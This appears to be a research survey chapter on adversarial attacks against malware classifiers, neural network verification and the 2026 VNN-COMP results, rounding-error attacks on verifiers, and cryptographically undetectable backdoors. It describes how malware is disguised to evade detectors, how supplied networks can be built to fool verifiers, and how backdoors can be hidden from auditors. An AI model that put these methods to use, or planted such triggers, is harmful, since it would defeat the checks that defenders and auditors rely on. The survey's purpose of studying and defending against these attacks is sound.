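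Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack exists only if some permitted change to the features would also fool the classifier. A defender who proves that no such change exists has therefore ruled out every real attack, provided the permitted changes include all those a real attacker could cause. But finding a feature change that fools the classifier doesn't prove that a real attack exists, because there may be no working file with those features. It does prove this if the attacker can set every feature at will, which is roughly the case with pixels.

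They tested the framework on Android apps. Their target, DREBIN, adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses it contains. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both classifiers. The attack copied working pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones and placed them behind conditions that are always false but hard for an analysis program to identify as false. The new code never ran, so the malware behaved as before. To avoid suspicion, each added piece could introduce at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

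The data set contained about 170,000 apps, a tenth of them malicious. Excluding apps on which the attack software crashed, every malicious app it processed got past both classifiers, usually after less than 100 seconds of code modification. Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading DREBIN, but the resulting apps were about as similar to ordinary benign apps in size and other statistics. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features overestimates how much protection the hardening gives. Hardening also lowered detection before any attack, from 90% of the malicious test apps with DREBIN to 69% with Sec-SVM.

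### Evading PDF classifiers by trial and error

An attacker can also succeed while knowing very little about the classifier. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (NDSS 2016), Xu, Qi and Evans attacked two detectors of malicious PDFs. PDFrate combines the votes of a thousand decision trees. Hidost uses paths in the PDF's tree as features for a support vector machine, a method that separates two classes by a boundary. Neither detector is a neural network, but the attack works on any classifier that returns a score. The attacker could submit unlimited files and see each file's score, and the classifier did not change in response.

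The method imitates evolution:

1. Make 48 variants of a malicious PDF by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting objects. The new objects come from three benign PDFs.
2. Open each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a PDF reader installed, and check that it still tries to contact the same internet addresses.
3. Replace the variants that no longer work, keep those that look most benign to the classifier, and mutate them again, for up to 20 generations.

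The search also reused sequences of changes that had worked on other files. For each of the 500 malicious PDFs in the experiment, it found a working variant that evaded PDFrate and one that evaded Hidost. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and five for Hidost.

Hidost's designers built it to resist evasion and reported that the strongest mimicry attack they could conceive raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. As with defensive distillation, the designers' own attack was too weak. It only added content, because they assumed that deleting anything would break the malware. But that assumption doesn't fully explain the failure, because 761 of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost also only added content.

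Xu and colleagues blame superficial features. In one example, inserting pages reduced a file's PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The most influential change was the increase in the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Most malicious PDFs in the training data had no fonts because their authors hadn't bothered to include any text. PDFrate had therefore learned to rely on a habit that malware authors could easily drop.

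The 500 files came from an archive of 10,980. Most of the others dropped out because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, which is a limitation of the experiment and doesn't suggest that they would be harder to disguise. Hidost detected only 502 of the 1,384 files that had passed the earlier checks, so it missed most of them before the attack began.

Hiding the score may not stop such a search. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports that an attacker who saw only whether each file passed achieved a 100% evasion rate against the same two detectors.

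### Proving robustness to changes in the file tree

Chen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2020) combined the attacker model used in security research with the proofs used in verification research. Because evasion attacks insert and delete parts of a PDF's tree, the paper defines the distance between two PDFs as the number of top-level branches in which they differ. Adding one page or a thousand pages counts as a distance of one, because all pages are in the same branch. The trees in their data had up to 42 top-level branches.

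They stated five properties. Each requires the classifier to keep labelling a malicious PDF as malicious, whatever the attacker does within these limits:

- **A:** delete anything within one branch
- **B:** insert anything within one branch
- **C:** delete anything within two branches
- **D:** insert anything within all but one of the branches
- **E:** insert anything anywhere

These properties have the same form as local robustness, except that the pixel distance is replaced. They cover a huge number of files. Under property B, the pages branch alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ different lists of features. Many of these lists correspond to broken files that could do no harm. Including them makes the property harder to satisfy, but a proof is still just as valid.

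Chen and colleagues used certified training, which they call verifiably robust training, on a small neural network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs. They computed the bounds with symbolic intervals, the method used by the verifier ReluVal. They then tried to verify each property on 3,416 malicious test PDFs, and the table gives the percentage for which it was proved.

| Classifier | Accuracy | False alarms | A | B | C | E |
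|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95 | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained for A and B | 99.92 | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 99.04 | 1.78 | 7.67 | 99.04 | 0 | 99.04 |
| Verifiably trained for A and B | 99.74 | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 |
| Verifiably trained for A, B and E | 99.15 | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.99 |

The monotonic classifier is a rival design in which adding features can never make a file look more benign. An attacker therefore cannot disguise malware just by inserting features, but the design gives little protection against deleting them.

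A zero in the table means that the verifier proved nothing, but some attacks may still fail. When Chen and colleagues used gradients to attack the adversarially trained network within property B, it still detected 84.6% of the files. Under property E, it detected 94.7%. E permits every insertion that B does, so the best attack under E must work at least as well as the best attack under B. The gradient attack must therefore have missed many successful changes under E, where the true detection rate is at most 84.6% and could be far lower.

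Even a small false alarm rate matters when most scanned files are harmless. Suppose a company scans a million PDFs, of which 1,000 are malicious. The ordinary network would flag about 700 harmless files, the network trained for A and B about 5,600, and the one trained for A, B and E about 18,900. Chen and colleagues chose small distances partly to limit false alarms, since earlier attempts to retrain malware classifiers on adversarial examples had produced false alarm rates of up to 85%.

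### What attackers outside the properties achieved

A real attacker has no reason to stay within the five properties, so Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who didn't.

An improved version of Xu and colleagues' evolutionary search eventually got every file it tried past the network trained for A and B. It had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues present this as more work for the attacker, but Pierazzi and colleagues' results suggest that the number of changed features is a poor measure of effort. Computing time is a better measure. The search took between three days and two weeks for each network, or at most about 40 minutes per file. A criminal with a hundred desktop computers could run it without much difficulty, though it would be a nuisance with only one.

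Another attacker instead started with a benign PDF and inserted malicious code. The properties cover only changes to malicious files, so the proofs did not apply to this attack. The network trained for A and B detected none of the 250 files made this way. The one trained for A, B and E detected 50.8%, slightly more than the monotonic classifier's 48.8%.

The most informative test used adaptive attacks. Against the monotonic classifier, the attacker moved the malicious code to a different trigger point in the file, and detection fell to zero within ten feature changes. Against the network trained for A, B and E, the attacker combined this move with insertions and deletions scattered over many branches. After three weeks the network still detected 44% of the files, and the search had stopped making progress. Chen and colleagues said that the attack needed further improvement, so a stronger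 version may lower that figure.

Chen and colleagues also ran attacks in the feature space, where the result didn't have to be a working file. Under unrestricted gradient attacks, the neural networks detected an average of only 0.62% of malicious inputs. When the researchers turned the altered features back into PDFs, the classifiers withstood 94.25% of the attacks, because the changes had often broken the malware. The feature-space results alone would have greatly understated how well the classifiers withstood these attacks when real files were required.

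### Do the attackers in research papers exist?

Malware detectors face obvious attackers, yet researchers often studied changes that no attacker could use. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued more broadly that most papers on defences set rules for the attacker that match no real security threat. They said that anyone who studies a set of rules as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a real situation where those rules apply. Goodfellow, who had helped to popularise small perturbations, co-wrote the paper.

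A cheque fraudster who wants a bank to misread a 7 has no reason to keep every pixel within 0.1 of its original value. They could smudge the digit or write a different one.

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a position paper for the SaTML conference, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and universities examined what attackers actually do and reviewed recent work on adversarial machine learning at the top security conferences. They could not identify a single attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). They found that attackers rely on simple tactics, and they urged researchers to consider an attack's cost when describing a threat. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point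 to systems that watch a network for intruders. Outsiders can't see inside these systems or query them freely, so the paper considers most defences against gradient attacks to offer too little benefit for their cost.

This evidence is incomplete because defenders learn mainly about the attacks they detect. Attackers can also succeed without gradients. Xu and colleagues used none and evaded both detectors every time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly argues that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, much as a gradient attack does but less efficiently. Gradient attacks are still useful to defenders because they efficiently find weaknesses that a patient attacker would find by trial and error.

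For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023, published at USENIX Security 2024), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 industry practitioners who build and run these systems, and compared their answers with the threat models of the six most studied kinds of attack. All six applied to some systems in use, but researchers often gave the attacker more information than an outsider could usually get, for example about the model or its training data. This supports the criticism that the threats are possible but papers exaggerate how easy they are, which is milder than Gilmer and colleagues' criticism.

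Researchers who study small perturbations can reply that their test is a minimum. An attacker who can change an image in any way can also change it slightly, so a classifier that fails against slight changes also fails against the real attacker. This argument is sound for images, where nearly every small change produces a valid image. It is much weaker for malware, because a small change to the features may not correspond to any working file, as Chen and colleagues' gradient attacks showed. The test may still have some value for malware, since Chen and colleagues cite work by Tong and colleagues in which robustness to unrealistic feature changes carried over to realistic attacks.

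In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff and colleagues questioned whether most organisations need robust models, since making a model robust lowers its accuracy and costs money, while many of the attacks are unlikely or easier to stop by other means. They accepted that some organisations face attackers who justify the expense. Malware detection looks like such a case, since malware authors already disguise their files. But Xu and colleagues' experiment also shows how other defences can help. All 500 of their files exploited one of two flaws in Adobe's PDF reader that had been catalogued in 2007 and 2009. A company that kept its software up to date would presumably have been safe from all of them, however badly its classifier performed.

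Malware has since become a standard test problem for verifiers. *Case Study: Neural Network Malware Detection Verification for Feature and Image Datasets* (Robinette et al., 2024) verifies some classifiers that take a program's features as input and others that take the program as an image. Each pixel typically represents a byte of the file, so slightly changing every pixel's value would corrupt most programs. A proof of robustness to such changes would mainly cover changes that no attacker would make.

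The 2026 verification competition included a malware benchmark called MalBeWare, whose networks have about 4,000 inputs and 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters. Verifiers had proved many of its properties a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). But Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained a description of the benchmark when they published the 2026 results, so their report doesn't specify which changes to a file the proofs cover.

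## The verification competition: how far verifiers reach and how they err

MalBeWare is one of 30 benchmarks in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which researchers have held every year since 2020. The competition's results are the best public record of which networks verifiers can handle, and they give some idea of how often verifiers are wrong.

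### Rules and the burden of proof

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For example, the property might be that a digit classifier is locally robust around a particular image of a 7, and the time limit might be 100 seconds. The verifier can return that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, using settings chosen by the tool's developers.

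A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero for a timeout or "unknown". The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the results.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample works, the tools that answered "holds" lose 150 points. If nobody supplies a valid one, the organisers accept "holds" as correct. This rule is sensible, but a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds the counterexample. The number of penalties is therefore a lower bound on the number of false proofs, just as the number of failures that testers find is a lower bound on the number in a system.

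Under the rules, a tool can also gain points on average by answering "holds" without a proof, as long as its chance of a penalty is below one in 16. One tool, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones, and may answer "holds" if they show no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. In 2026 SobolBox received credit for 204 of them and had two penalties in total. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it received credit for nine "holds" answers, although no other tool proved more than eight.

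### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. Like most leading tools, it combines bound propagation with a search method called branch and bound.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest kind of bound propagation. CROWN, from which α,β-CROWN developed, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

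**α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1**

The verifier can add and subtract these lines as formulas, layer by layer, until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the input. Each ReLU can have its own α, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, that the specification is y ≤ 0.6, and that the network computes:

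**y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)**

The true maximum of y is 0.5, so the specification holds, but the simpler methods cannot prove it:

- **Intervals.** The first ReLU outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so y ≤ 1.
- **Straight lines.** The first ReLU outputs at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at least α(x − 0.5). With α = 0, this again gives y ≤ 1. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and y ≤ 0.75. No other α does better.
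- **Branching.** If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0, so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first outputs x and the second at least x − 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. This proves the specification.

Branch and bound repeats the last step as often as necessary. Where the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits a ReLU or the input range into two cases and computes new bounds for each. It drops a case once the bounds prove the property there. Reluplex also split ReLUs, but α,β-CROWN builds the conditions for each case into the bound calculation. It runs this calculation on a graphics processor (GPU), which can work on many cases at once. The number of cases can still grow exponentially.

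Verifiers also use attacks that security researchers developed. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, a standard attack. It tries to prove the property only if the attack fails.

### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools competed on the 24 benchmarks of the main track, which had 3,373 instances and a maximum score of 2,400. The last column counts wrong answers together with claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample.

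| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
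| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Agate received 955 of the 1,135 penalties. Its developer describes it as an early implementation and says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. Bright was also still under development, and n2v was competing for the first time, but neither received any penalties.

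*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranked the established tools NeuralSAT and nnenum second and sixth. In 2026, 86 of NeuralSAT's penalties and 54 of nnenum's came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers. The published totals don't separate faulty counterexamples from false proofs, which are much harder for a user to detect.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months for Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck had no penalties, and its score was 97% of the winner's. This is good evidence that AI can now write competitive verifiers. As with verifiers written by people, anyone can check its 1,161 counterexamples without knowing how it works, but a user has to trust its code to accept its 1,947 proofs.

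The competition also shows how much faster verifiers have become. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. In 2017, Reluplex needed about ten days for most of the same problems and left five unsettled. Better hardware accounts for some of the difference.

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the main track, but a user can't assume it would verify 94% of ordinary networks, because the participants vote on which benchmarks to include, and the people who propose them often design the networks and properties with verifiers in mind. SuperSimple settled 46% of the instances, so nearly half of them required no sophisticated method.

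### How large a network can be

The table gives the size of some of the networks and the number of instances that α,β-CROWN settled. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Generated camera images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
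| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier, has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. These properties allow anywhere from one to all 150,528 pixel values to change, but Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes could be. The networks that generate camera images have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. On the traffic-sign networks, which round most of their internal values to +1 or −1, no tool proved any property.

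Some of the proofs cover very small changes. One benchmark tests whether a robot's classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves by on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a four-thousandth of a degree. The leading tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but vibration alone would move a robot's camera further than the benchmark does.

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products are loose. The transformers in the competition classify small photographs and have only two or three layers. Their designers replaced one standard component, layer normalisation, with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the properties allow each colour value to change by one brightness level.

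The tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 of the transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This may be a real advance, but false proofs would have been hard to detect on this benchmark. Its designers had removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it received ten penalties elsewhere. Someone should check its transformer proofs independently before relying on them.

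### GPT-style language models

In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier analyses only the small network that classifies them. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Even for these tiny networks, 61% of the properties were false.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and certified next-token predictions by GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They believe nobody had previously reported verifying a model this size from input to output. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is about 1,400 times larger.

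The certificates cover only tiny changes to the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no text other than the original. Someone attacking a chatbot types words, so the certificates don't yet cover any change they could make.

The certificates for the whole model also depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor of 2. They have a formula that gives a guaranteed bound on this error, but they used the sampled estimate because it is tighter. A verifier that relies on such an estimate is not strictly sound. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 test cases, 150 of them on GPT-2, which is the kind of evidence security researchers usually accept. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified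 41% of cases, while attacks had failed to refute 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

The method may already be useful for studying how language models work. Earlier researchers found two attention heads, components that select which tokens to draw information from, in GPT-2's first layer that respond to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with embedding changes of up to 0.0005. They proved that one head kept its main target in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other in only one sentence. These first-layer proofs don't rely on the sampled estimate. A failed proof doesn't establish that the second head's target moves. Still, the difference is large, and examining the heads on unaltered sentences would not have revealed it.

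Another approach is to change the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in GPT-2 with a symbolic program simple enough to verify, and proves properties of the result on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

Memory is another obstacle, because standard bound-propagation software must fit all its matrices on one processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) spreads the work across several processors with techniques used to train large models. This makes room for larger networks but would not by itself tighten the bounds.

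### Attacks that exploit rounding

Most verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Verification researchers knew that rounding could make a proof unsound, and later work showed that an attacker could exploit the rounding.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the commercial solver Gurobi. In their first scenario, the network is fixed and the attacker chooses only the images. The attack has three steps:

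1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove it robust. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the permitted radius that comes closest to getting a different label.
3. Make random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that image until rounding errors in the real network change its label.

The result is an adversarial example that the verifier has "proved" cannot exist. Jia and Rinard attacked several implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs. Each implementation rounds differently, so an attacker has to search each one separately for adversarial examples.

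This refutes the verifier's claim, but a cheque fraudster would gain little from it. The attack works on images at the edge of what the verifier can prove, and a fraudster who can change a pixel by 0.1 can probably also change it by 0.11. In Jia and Rinard's second scenario, which is more serious, the attacker also supplies the network, and the victim runs a verifier to decide whether to accept it. The attacker can then choose an architecture and weights that cause large rounding errors. Jia and Rinard made CROWN give wrong results this way.

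Zombori and colleagues (2021) also attacked a verifier through its arithmetic. They exploited numerical errors inside the solver the verifier relied on, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). Verifiers based on bound propagation can avoid this weakness by rounding every bound outwards, as ReluVal does.

Szász and colleagues showed that rounding outwards is still not enough. Their argument depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ has no effect, because the result needs one more digit than the format can hold. The same sum therefore has two different results:

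**(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1**

The correct answer is 1. A verifier that adds in the second order computes lower and upper bounds of exactly 1, which are sound for the ideal network. But if the deployed network adds in the first order, it outputs 0, which is outside those bounds. The order depends on the hardware and software, and it can vary randomly between runs when many processors share the work.

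An attacker who designs the network can use such a sum as a switch. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a chosen environment. Such a network can appear harmless in the verifier's analysis but misclassify most inputs on the customer's machine. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the customer's machine would still compute a different function.

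In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so it matters mainly in borderline cases. These attacks are important because the adversary is the network's supplier. Verification researchers had mostly assumed an attacker who supplies inputs to a network its owner trusts. Once people use a verifier to vet networks from strangers, a supplier has a reason to attack the verifier, and can deliberately build a misleading network that would be far less likely to arise by accident.

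### Testing the verifiers

Competition organisers and verifier developers have begun to look for errors more deliberately. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which some properties have hidden counterexamples. Gradient attacks are unlikely to find these counterexamples, so an unsound verifier is more likely to declare the properties proved. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 instances correctly and received a penalty on the other, its only one in the main track. Vibecheck won the benchmark because it had no penalties, although it left seven instances unsettled. NeuralSAT had eight penalties.

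Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed a benchmark that adapts Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random 3-SAT problem, and half of the problems are solvable. The benchmark's designer knows every answer in advance, so a false proof would be detectable even if no other tool found the counterexample. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers as the standard for scoring. Four tools settled all 100 instances, while SuperSimple had 14 penalties.

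In 2026 the organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions had let a counterexample break the specification's limits by a small margin, to allow for rounding errors. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted a slightly looser version. A counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on that input in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that answered "holds".

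The new rule makes the results reproducible but does not fully solve the problem that Szász and colleagues identified. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software rounds, so its output can differ from the ideal network's. A borderline counterexample might work on the competition's machine and fail on another.

### Proofs that a small program can check

These tests can reveal errors in a verifier but can't prove that it has none. Users don't have to trust a verifier's code if it writes out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues proposed this for neural networks in 2022, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

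The earlier example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), shows how such a proof can work. To prove that y never exceeds 0.6, the verifier records that it split on the sign of x and gives a reason for each case. Let b be the output of the second ReLU. For x ≥ 0, a counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

- y = x − b
- b ≥ x − 0.5
- y > 0.6

The first two give y ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the third. For x ≤ 0, y is −b, and b is never negative, so y cannot exceed 0.6 there either. In a larger network, the verifier supplies multipliers for each case. Multiplying the linear conditions by these and adding the results gives an impossible statement such as 0 > 0.1. Finding the right splits and multipliers may take hours, but the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, which it can do with exact fractions.

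A checkable proof reduces the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for a guarantee to hold. Without one, the base includes the verifier's search code, its GPU libraries and often a commercial solver, such as Gurobi, which several of the 2026 tools use. PyRAT is itself closed-source. Its developers say that it allows for rounding, but they claim this only for CPU calculations, not GPU ones. The parser that reads the specification must also be correct. The first version of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and these differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0 comes with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

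A checkable proof lets the user leave the search code and the solver out of the trusted computing base, which still includes the checker, the parser, the hardware and the specification. It would also matter much less whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier. NeuralSAT's developers have since published work on generating and checking proofs. VNN-COMP still accepts a "holds" result without a proof, but Ladner and colleagues list requiring one as a longer-term goal.

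A checked proof about the ideal network still does not guarantee anything about a deployed network that adds numbers in a different order. One solution is to deploy networks that calculate with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order as long as the totals stay within the computer's range. Jia and Rinard recommended such networks for this reason. Szász and colleagues suggest that a related approach, fixed-point arithmetic with a known limit on rounding errors, might lead to proofs that hold for the deployed network.

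## Backdoors planted by the party that trains the network

In the work of Jia and Rinard and of Szász and colleagues, the most serious attacks on verifiers required the attacker to have built the network. Verification usually takes a network's weights as given, but a dishonest supplier can choose weights that contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications the company has never seen. But the company may have built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as a different last digit in the amount requested, gets the loan approved. The company could then charge applicants for making such changes to their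 applications.

### What "undetectable" means

Earlier researchers usually called a backdoor undetectable if it had got past existing detectors. This is weak evidence that the backdoor can't be detected, just as a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Goldwasser and colleagues used a definition from cryptography that covers every efficient detector, including those not yet invented.

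Suppose there are two training procedures, an honest one and one that plants a backdoor and also outputs a secret key. An auditor receives a network from one of them and runs a test A, which outputs 1 if it judges the network to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A:

**| P(A(backdoored network) = 1) − P(A(honest network) = 1) | is negligible**

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n sets the level of security and is roughly the key length. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n as n grows.

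Cryptographers generally define an adversary by limiting its computing time and leaving its strategy open. Here the adversary is the bank's auditor, who is trying to uncover the supplier's secret. The backdoor can stay hidden even if the auditor knows exactly how the supplier plants backdoors and lacks only the key. Security researchers used this standard, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to criticise weak defences, but here it describes how well the attacker is protected.

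### A backdoor hidden from anyone who only runs the network

The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The supplier takes an ordinary network h and adds a part that checks whether the input x contains a valid signature:

**if x contains a valid signature, output the answer the attacker chose; otherwise output h(x)**

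A signature is short compared with a large input, so the supplier can fit one into small changes to the input. An auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored network and h. This property, called black-box undetectability, is possible for any network if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography requires at least the assumption that they exist. Even someone who has seen many triggered applications cannot produce a new one without the key.

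*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that an auditor who can read the weights can easily find the signature check. The auditor would then know about the backdoor but still be unable to trigger it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version of such a backdoor for image classifiers, although checking the signatures took a lot of computation.

### A backdoor hidden from someone who reads the weights

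White-box undetectability means that an auditor cannot detect the backdoor even with the full list of weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. The supplier follows the training procedure but draws the random weights so that they look like Gaussian noise while hiding a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every first-layer output, which reverses the decision.

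Telling these numbers from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, such as estimating the shortest distance between two lattice points. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers know of no efficient method for the hardest cases of these problems, even on a quantum computer. A similar backdoor for networks with one layer of ReLUs relies on a different assumption, that finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard.

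These results are narrower than the signature construction. They apply to networks with one hidden layer, and anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract the two versions to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add a more damaging criticism of the Fourier version. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no advantage.

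Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that does give an advantage. It works in deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses n input numbers into m, provided the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. With the key, the supplier can change any input by an amount that should alter the output, yet leave the output almost unchanged. This could help someone disguise one input as another, but that is different from being able to reverse a loan decision.

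Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell these networks from honest ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the difference in the formula above is at most about √(m/n). Compressing a million numbers into 100 gives a bound of 0.01, while compressing 10,000 into 100 gives 0.1, which is large for a security guarantee. Honest networks of this design also contain pairs of inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently. The supplier's advantage is knowing such a pair, and an auditor could not tell from the network whether the supplier knows one.

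*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) moves closer to networks in use by extending the approach based on faint patterns to already-trained image classifiers. It also notes that a method for hiding backdoors in arbitrary networks, including language models, remains impractical because it depends on a way of scrambling programs that takes a great deal of computation.

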